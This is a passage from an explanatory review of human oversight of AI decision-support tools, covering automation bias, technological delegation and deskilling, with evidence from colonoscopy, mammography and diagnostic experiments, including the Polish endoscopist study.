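# Meaningful Human Control over AI Decision Support, Technological Delegation and De-professionalisation

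## Decision support and the worry about delegating to technology

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, alert or draft for a decision that the person formally makes. Doctors, judges, pilots and caseworkers in public agencies all use such systems. Critics doubt that the professional's formal authority means much once the advice becomes good. They fear that professionals will stop looking closely, lose the ability to judge without help, and end up signing decisions that the software has in effect made. Many of them call for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. It means control in which a person's reasons and abilities shape the outcome, so that the person can fairly be held responsible for it.

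Medical systems of this kind date from the 1970s. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) recall in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* that people were already arguing then about physicians' autonomy and who would be at fault when a doctor followed a computer's recommendation. Traditionally, the software compares a patient's characteristics with a store of medical knowledge and presents the result to a clinician, who decides. Many systems still use if-then rules, such as showing a warning if a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Others use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large datasets, and their users often cannot see why the system made a particular recommendation.

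### Software that watches a colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the rectum and along the colon to look for polyps, growths on the bowel lining, some of which turn into cancer. Even well-trained endoscopists miss some polyps. In April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the sale of GI Genius, the first device to use machine learning to help find them. The software analyses the video during the examination. When it detects a possible lesion, it marks the area with a green square and plays a short, quiet sound. It does not classify the growth or suggest what to do about it. The endoscopist decides whether the square contains a lesion and whether to sample it, remove it or leave it alone.

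The FDA relied on a randomised trial of 700 patients in Italy, and the main analysis covered 263 who had come for screening or routine surveillance. Endoscopists using the software found at least one laboratory-confirmed adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer in 55.1% of patients, compared with 42.0% for endoscopists without it. Patients in the software group also had more biopsies, including slightly more of tissue that turned out not to be an adenoma, but the extra biopsies caused no recorded injuries.

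The trial's measure is close to the adenoma detection rate, the standard measure of how well an endoscopist searches. The rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. An endoscopist who finds one or more in 70 of 200 examinations has a rate of 35%, the target that two US professional societies set in 2024. According to *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Schoenfeld, 2024), the rate covers patients from about age 45 who come for screening, surveillance or diagnosis. The societies exclude incomplete examinations, surveillance of inflammatory bowel disease, and patients who come because another screening test was positive.

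Endoscopists care about the adenoma detection rate because it predicts cancer risk. Jain, Javier and colleagues (2026), in *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, cite a large study in which each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between a clear examination and the next one due. They also point out that the measure is crude. Five adenomas in one patient count the same as one, so an endoscopist can relax after the first find without lowering the score. Many of the extra growths that software helps to find are very small, and according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), nobody yet knows whether finding them reduces deaths from cancer.

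When the software is running, the rate measures the combined performance of the endoscopist and the software. Only examinations with the software switched off show what the endoscopist can do alone, so researchers at four Polish centres compared unassisted examinations from before and after the centres introduced the software.

### Where advising ends and deciding begins

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist watches a moving picture for eight minutes or more as the camera comes back out, making many small judgements that nobody records. Passing any stretch of lining without a second look is a decision not to investigate it. A green square from the software prompts a second look, but the absence of a square can matter as much if the endoscopist takes it to mean that the tissue is healthy. The software's output has then determined whether that patch of bowel is investigated, although the software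 has no authority over that decision. This is technological delegation, the transfer of a decision in practice from a person to a system whose formal role is only to advise.

How much a designer automates also depends on the function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that automation can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Polyp-detection software does part of the analysis. Some newer software also classifies the polyp, which brings it nearer to selecting the decision. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (2026) explains that a doctor could use that classification to leave a tiny polyp in place, or to remove and discard it without sending it to a laboratory.

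A 2016 US statute attempts to draw the line between advising and deciding by exempting some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One of the conditions listed in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is that the software must enable health professionals to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they are not intended to "rely primarily" on it. Because this condition concerns the software's intended use, a hospital could buy software that meets it and still have delegation in the critics' sense if its doctors never open the explanations.

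### The argument in four steps

In September 2019 Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, asked the Italian Committee for Bioethics for its views on AI in healthcare. *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2020), the committee's reply, warns that an expert system that becomes "optimal in suggesting" decisions risks reducing human attention and, as a possible consequence, human skills. The committee saw this as a nearer concern than the popular fear of machines escaping human control, which it considered a distant prospect. When discussing doctors and patients, it also described the delegation of decisions as a more immediate danger than the replacement of doctors.

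Laura Palazzani, a philosopher of law who edited that opinion, developed the thought a year later. Palazzani (2021), in *AI and health*, calls the problem "technological delegation" and carries it through to responsibility and to the care of the patient. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A system that becomes very good at suggesting decisions lowers the attention of the people it advises.
2. As attention falls, their skills decline.
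3. They become less responsible for the decisions they sign.
4. Choices become artificial, and the relationship between doctor and patient grows poorer or disappears.

Palazzani puts all of these steps in a single sentence, but they are better treated as separate claims because they need different kinds of support. Whether doctors' attention and skill decline is an empirical question, which researchers can answer by watching where doctors look and testing them without the software. The claim about responsibility is partly empirical (do doctors feel less answerable?) and partly moral (is it less fair to blame them?). The claim about patients is also partly empirical (do they trust their doctors less?) and partly moral (is care steered by software worse even when the patient notices nothing?).

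Nor does each step necessarily follow from the one before. An endoscopist can attend closely to every green square and still lose the habit of searching unprompted. Responsibility can also be in doubt without any loss of skill, as when an endoscopist cannot explain why a system recommended what it did. Neither Italian text contains measurements of the sequence, and Palazzani writes cautiously of a "risk" and a "possible consequence".

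The argument assumes that the software gives good advice. Users of a poor system have reason to stay alert, or they turn it off. If the argument is right, more accurate software would make the problem worse rather than solve it.

One objection is that losing the doctor's skill may not matter much if the software outperforms the doctor. The committee considered this possibility and answered mainly by appealing to empathy and "true understanding", which it thought only humans possess. That may be a good reason to keep a human at the bedside, but it is a weak reason to preserve a doctor's ability to find polyps. The committee also observed that a system that has learned from past cases can fail on a case unlike any before. This supports a stronger answer, because somebody needs the skill to notice when the system fails.

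Patients interviewed for *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* (2026) made a similar point. Some worried that clinicians would lose their competence by leaving the task to machines, and one imagined a power cut revealing that society had lost its old skills. Yet the use of AI had not affected these patients' trust in their clinicians, which rested on things like reassurance and clear communication. This is evidence against the fourth step, at least while a human still performs the examination. The committee itself recognised that the opposite could happen, since software that takes over routine work might leave doctors more time for patients.

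As a remedy, the committee proposed "significant human control", which it explained as supervision and attention. Palazzani's more demanding version requires attention, contribution, supervision and responsibility, as well as "control" itself, which makes the definition partly circular. Attention and responsibility directly address two of the predicted losses. Palazzani does not define contribution, the least familiar item, but it can reasonably be read to mean that the human must add something to the outcome beyond what the system's output already determines. Palazzani warns that without such control the machine "captures" the decision and the human role vanishes, which the article calls the *effet moutonnier*, or sheep effect. Neither text specifies how much attention or how large a contribution would be enough.

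The committee's only precedent for this is in a footnote about aviation. It noted that intelligent assistance in the cockpit risks lowering pilots' attention, and that pilots therefore train frequently on simulators. The comparison is relevant to attention and perhaps to skill, but not to patients. The committee did not carry the remedy over to medicine. In its recommendations on training, it called for courses that combine medicine with computer science or data science, but did not mention regular practice with the software switched off.

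*Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026), an article for practising gastroenterologists, uses the autopilot analogy to suggest the opposite, that endoscopists who work with detection software redistribute their mental effort and do not necessarily lose skill. Sutton and colleagues describe both possibilities. Long use of a decision-support system may weaken users' skills, as long use of a calculator weakens mental arithmetic. But some systems, mostly educational ones, have a "carry-over effect", in which users learn from them until they no longer need them. A green square could teach an endoscopist either to recognise flat, easily missed lesions or to wait for green squares, and analogies cannot show which will happen.

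### Degrees of delegation

Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, found that endoscopists delegate to polyp-detection software to different degrees, whereas in the Italian argument a doctor either delegates or does not. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists with direct experience of the software, chosen from early, middle and late career stages, for 30 to 45 minutes each, and sorted the answers into three patterns. In primary delegation, the endoscopist treats an alert as the first evidence of a polyp and responds at once. In supervisory delegation, the endoscopist does the searching and the software runs in the background as a safety net. In minimal delegation, the endoscopist ignores the software or leaves it off.

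How endoscopists used the software was closely related to their career stage. Early-career endoscopists relied on it most. They often responded to every alert, including alerts for tiny growths that may have had no clinical importance, and said that it eased their fear of missing something. Mid-career endoscopists usually relied on their own inspection, learned to ignore false alarms and consulted the software when they were unsure. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it. They found the alerts distracting and doubted that the software showed them much they would have missed. Several tried it again every few months and were disappointed each time. Two participants, both heavily involved in research, did not fit the pattern.

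Trust explained part of the difference. Barkun and colleagues distinguish trust that the software finds polyps that matter from trust that it fits into the work. False alarms damage the second kind of trust, and some earlier studies counted 26 or 27 in a single examination, most of them brief. A few endoscopists had little confidence in the current product but kept using it because they expected later versions to improve. The researchers wonder whether some of them just did not want to look resistant to progress.

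None of the 13 endoscopists reported relying solely on the software to find polyps. This is some reassurance against the strongest version of the worry, in which the human decides in name only, but the sample is small and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Interviews are also poorly suited to this question because they record what endoscopists believe about their own habits, and people find it hard to notice their own lapses of attention.

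If the career pattern holds up in larger studies, the risk from delegating would fall mostly on endoscopists who have had the least time to build the skill, because they delegate most. The most experienced would avoid that risk by giving up the software's help, but they would also miss any adenomas it would have found for them. The pattern may also explain why detection software does better in trials than in ordinary practice. Barkun and colleagues conjecture that trial protocols keep doctors engaged with the software, whereas in daily work each doctor chooses how far to use it. Results from routine care would then average over endoscopists who respond to every alert and others who have switched the software off.

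## How reliable advice lowers human attention

Palazzani's argument begins with the claim that very good advice lowers attention. Interviews with endoscopists could not settle whether good software makes them look less carefully, but experiments come closer to an answer. Researchers can give professionals deliberately wrong advice, or track their eye movements while the software misses something.

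Attention can fail for different reasons. An endoscopist at the end of a long list may miss a polyp because watching for rare things gets harder the longer it goes on, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance. Complacency is a response to a system's record. An endoscopist whose software has missed nothing for weeks may stop searching the stretches of bowel where it marks nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, against other available evidence. An endoscopist who removes healthy-looking tissue because the software marked it shows this bias. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate. The decline in vigilance is easier to tell apart, because it happens with or without software. Software may even compensate for it, because computers do not tire, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation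 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

The resulting mistakes come in two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, for example by taking an unnecessary biopsy of tissue inside a green square. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, for example by passing over a polyp that no square marked.

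### When checking pays

Someone who checks less is not necessarily careless. Checking takes time, and the time is well spent only if

e × d × L > c

where e is the system's error rate, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check.

In an invented example, software fills in forms for a caseworker. Checking a form takes one minute and catches half of all errors, and an error that slips through takes 60 minutes to fix. If the software gets 10% of forms wrong, each check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes. If a better version gets only 1% wrong, each check saves an average of 0.3 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so a caseworker who is as conscientious as before now has a good reason to stop checking. The break-even point is an error rate of about 3.3%.

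Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said that how much they checked its work depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Results can improve even when people check less. Out of 100 forms, the caseworker who checks the worse software lets five errors through, and the one who leaves the better software unchecked lets one through. If checks catch every error, the comparison reverses, because the caseworker with the worse software then lets none through. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which checks are perfect. A recruiter receives a machine's signal about a job candidate and can either act on it or make an effort of size C to learn for certain whether the candidate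 is good. The recruiter makes the effort only if, given the signal, the probability that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, that means between 10% and 90%.

As the machine becomes more precise, more candidates fall outside that range, so the recruiter examines fewer of them and misses some of the machine's errors. Combined accuracy therefore follows a U-shaped curve. It is perfect when the machine is useless, because the recruiter examines everybody, and when the machine never errs, but lower in between. This result assumes that recruiters always judge correctly when they make the effort. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and says that with fallible recruiters the curve would be J-shaped, with accuracy dipping and then rising above its starting point. The harm good advice can do therefore depends heavily on how accurate people are when they pay attention.

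The recruiter in this model is never careless, because they skip a check only when it would take more time than it is expected to save. Real inattention can fail to meet that standard in several ways. For example, the person who checks often bears the burden of checking, c, while somebody else bears the loss from an error, L. If an error harmed a patient as much as losing 60 hours, rather than 60 minutes, checking even the 1% system would be worth 18 minutes of a doctor's time, but a doctor with a full waiting room may not think the check is worth that long.

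People must also estimate e, and a reliable system gives them little evidence to do so. Even a user who checks every case and would catch any error has a better than one in three chance of seeing none in 100 cases from a system with a 1% error rate. A user who has stopped checking sees no errors, so cannot notice if the rate rises. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. People may also fail to learn from the errors they do see. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. However, the researchers had not told them whether the system had been validated, and they may have assumed that it was free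 of errors.

A system's error rate is also higher on hard cases than on average, so a sensible checker would spend less effort on easy cases and more on hard ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people do this. The researchers selected 122 items on which a model had low confidence, and it was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw the model's output on these items adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

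The effort needed to check advice also varies. An endoscopist can examine the tissue inside a green square in a moment. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes more effort because, as Sánchez observes, it requires much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

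### Following wrong advice

The best-known experiment on errors of commission used mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Radiologists grade them on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps determine whether a woman needs further tests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. The suggested grades were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

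| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, and Thomas Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he was surprised that even they were affected. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the grade. In a clinic, this error could send a healthy woman for further tests.

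These figures show that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so at work. The researchers chose the suggested grades themselves, without using an AI system. The error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may reflect help from the right ones.

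*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the last problem because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience protected readers completely in this small experiment, but only partly in the mammography one.

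Wrong advice also misled doctors who had studied the weaknesses of AI. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other half scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

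Those scores average over all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger, perhaps twice as large if the other three were unaffected. A course and the freedom to ignore the machine were not enough to prevent the harm. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training reduced that harm.

Evidence from ordinary practice is thinner and suggests a smaller effect. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. That acceptance rate is far below the failure rates among Dratsch's radiologists.

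### Missing what the software does not flag

Omissions are harder to study because nothing marks when they happen. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking cameras to study ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases in which the system failed, including 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm.

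For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six. This matters for the Italian committee's worry because the readers did much worse with the AI than alone, even though it gave them no false lead to follow.

Their eye movements changed far less. On these cases, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced searching, but a 6% change seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

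False alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On those 14 cases, specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with the software on, even though it showed three false prompts. This may be because an experienced reader can quickly check and dismiss a prompted spot, whereas checking an unmarked image means searching all of it. Readers did spend a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

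The study's design leaves room for doubt. All the readers worked without AI first, so practice or boredom could have affected the second round. They had little experience of using AI, and the researchers tested only one product. The mix of cases was also very different from that in normal screening. Screening finds roughly six cancers per 1,000 women, so if the software missed one in six, it would miss a cancer in one of every 1,000 cases, compared with nearly one in four in the test. Large losses on such rare cases are compatible with an overall gain, and AI-supported screening did find more cancers in a large Swedish trial.

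*The message matters*, a study of computer prompts in searches for rare cancers, cites earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when a prompt failed to highlight them than when they had no computer aid. When the software is right, however, it can improve attention. Researchers who tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms found that AI helped them focus more on suspicious areas and improved their accuracy (RSNA, 2025). Reading took about 30 seconds per examination with or without AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Redirecting attention in this way is harmful when a cancer lies outside the areas the software highlights.

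Programmers who supervise AI coding agents face a similar problem, because nothing in an agent's finished work shows where it went wrong. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave six tasks each to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participants had to make sure it met the requirements. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

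Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, although some of that time must have gone on the repair itself. Previous use of AI agents made no difference, but advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects while beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

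Visible failures made people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, it looks more like carelessness than a reasoned judgment, because one correct answer is weak evidence that a system that has just failed is now reliable.

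### Wrong advice from machines and from people

The term "automation bias" suggests that advice from machines has a particular influence on people. To test this, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each physician diagnosed eight cases using written advice, which was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the physicians that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

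Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to these results. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. Individual radiologists varied widely, with about 28% giving the wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with inaccurate advice and another 28% getting both right.

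On this evidence, errors of commission are largely a problem with advice in general, which weakens the claim that machines "capture" decisions in a way that colleagues do not. A hospital that replaced its software with second opinions would still have doctors following bad advice. Critics who blame the machine would therefore need a study that compares it with the human advice it replaces.

The experiment provides less evidence about complacency. Eight cases are too few to build the trust that comes from months of good advice, and the advice always named a diagnosis, so physicians could not mistake a lack of advice for a sign that nothing was wrong. Software also reaches physicians differently from a colleague's advice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software can give its opinion on every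 case before the physician has formed one, usually without any discussion. The same product may also repeat a mistake in hundreds of hospitals, whereas individual colleagues are more likely to make different mistakes. Machines may therefore differ from human advisers in their reliability, timing and reach, even if people are no more inclined to obey a machine than a person.

### Rejecting good advice

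Many professionals accept too little advice, whereas the Italian argument concerns people who accept too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let a random half use the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, so physicians who simply copied its answers would have done better than most of their colleagues. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

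Dell'Acqua's own experiment, often cited as proof that good AI makes people lazy, has the same problem. In it, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters received AI recommendations that were correct about 85% of the time, others about 75%, and all of them knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, accepted its recommendations more automatically and, according to Dell'Acqua, judged candidates less accurately.

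Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The last two figures are practically the same, and the worse AI's advantage became barely statistically significant on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. The two groups had also read differently worded descriptions of their AI, such as "very well" for one and "well" for the other, so the AI's accuracy may not have caused the difference. Collins doubts that the result on recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

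The larger loss is the gap between the 74.4% accuracy of recruiters with the better AI and the AI's own 85%. To score that much lower, the recruiters must have wrongly overruled the AI on at least a tenth of the candidates. They put in less effort and still rejected a good deal of correct advice, so lower attention does not always come with greater obedience.

How much people rely on AI advice seems to depend on who they are and what they are doing. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them. Its discussion contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied mostly on their own judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in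 Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the system, and sometimes their trust collapsed after they saw it make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range.

A general warning to be sceptical would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Professionals need to tell good advice from bad, and skill at the task often helps: the very experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions, and the advanced programmers caught more of the silent defects. But in Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters improved on the worse AI's advice, yet did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

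## How skills are lost, never acquired or wrongly learned

In the experiments on attention, skill gave some protection against bad advice. Palazzani's second claim is that relying on good advice weakens skill. If so, professionals would become less able to catch a system's errors at the same time as they stop looking for them.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which AI could harm clinicians' skills. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. For example, an endoscopist who used to find flat polyps unaided can no longer do so after years of using detection software. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a system does the work through which a person would have learned it, as when a trainee uses the software from the first examination and never learns to search for polyps. Mis-skilling is learning wrong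 habits or beliefs from a system's errors. If the software rarely marks a certain kind of growth, a trainee may conclude that such growths are harmless.

Deskilling mainly threatens experts and never-skilling mainly threatens learners, but the division is not strict. Doctors store much of what they know as "illness scripts", mental summaries of who gets a disease and how it appears. A senior doctor who has never met a particular disease has no script for it, so is in the same position as a novice. Greengrass suspects that doctors will ask for the most help with unfamiliar cases, which would also have taught them the most.

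People who perform poorly without the software may have lost skill, or they may be making less effort. An endoscopist may still be able to find flat polyps but search less carefully when the software is off, out of a habit of relying on it. A reminder might reverse this within a day. If the endoscopist tries hard and still misses the polyps, ability has declined and only practice will restore it. Detection rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers would also need to record how long endoscopists searched and where they looked, or test them in conditions that made everyone try hard.

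### Automation and lost practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of how automation erodes skill. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers of these systems automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator, who watched the automatic controls and took over when they failed.

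Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. They may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, and the work then demands more skill than usual.

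Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching cannot replace this experience. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. This problem is called never-skilling, a term that became common in medicine four decades later.

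The "final irony" in "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most investment in training. The Italian argument has the same structure, since better advice makes the problem worse.

Bainbridge's argument, supported by earlier studies of operators, fits some decision-support systems better than others. An operator in an automated plant stops controlling the process altogether, whereas an endoscopist using detection software still steers the camera and sees every image, and so can still practise searching during each examination. Whether they do depends on how far they delegate. Software that drafts a diagnosis before the doctor has thought about the case removes more of the practice.

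### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most prominent evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced polyp-detection software in November and December 2021. The software was part of a randomised trial, and it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the software in the roughly three months before its introduction and the three months after. It excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

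Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The main analysis covered 1,443 unassisted examinations, and a supplementary analysis added 734 performed with the software on.

| Period | Software | Examinations | Examinations that found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
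| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unassisted detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres and for most endoscopists, although four improved. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding made almost no difference.

The rate with the software on was also lower than the original rate. If the software is available in a share a of examinations, the overall detection rate is

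25.3a + 22.4(1 − a) = 22.4 + 2.9a

The overall rate rises as the software is used in more examinations, but it reaches only 25.3% when the software is always on, which is below the 28.4% recorded before the software was introduced. In the second period, the software was on in 53% of examinations and the overall rate was about 24%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the centres did worse after introducing the software, and that using it more often would have recovered only part of the loss.

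The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, however, because its confidence interval only just includes the possibility of no difference. It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. In both periods, endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 unassisted examinations. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

### Other explanations for the fall

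Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign endoscopists to be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. One important change was that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382.

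Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. A change of patients would also explain why the detection rate was low even with the software on. In that case 28.4% would be the wrong baseline, and the fair comparison would be within the second period, where the rate was 22.4% without the software and 25.3% with it. Among patients with at least one adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 1.9 in both periods. This is weak evidence for the same explanation, because careless searching would probably have lowered that average too, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest drop.

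The extra examinations could also have made endoscopists hurry. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel as the camera comes out.

Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good three months. Groups that score unusually high in one short period tend to score lower in the next, whatever happens in between. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male endoscopists fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

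Even if the software did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss the possibility that skills drifted for reasons unrelated to AI, but it also makes rapid deskilling less plausible. They attribute the fall to endoscopists becoming less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the software, which mostly describes a loss of effort. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when detection software was running. This helps to explain reduced searching with the software on, but does not show that the habit persists when it is off.

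Three members of the Polish team later called the study hypothesis-generating, in a reply to letters from other doctors. That description is fair, and many critics of medical AI have used the study much less cautiously.

### Studies in Japan and Norway

Other researchers have looked for the same effect and not found it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023 at a single Japanese centre that had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations that used the software with 2,356 that did not, matching the patients on recorded characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

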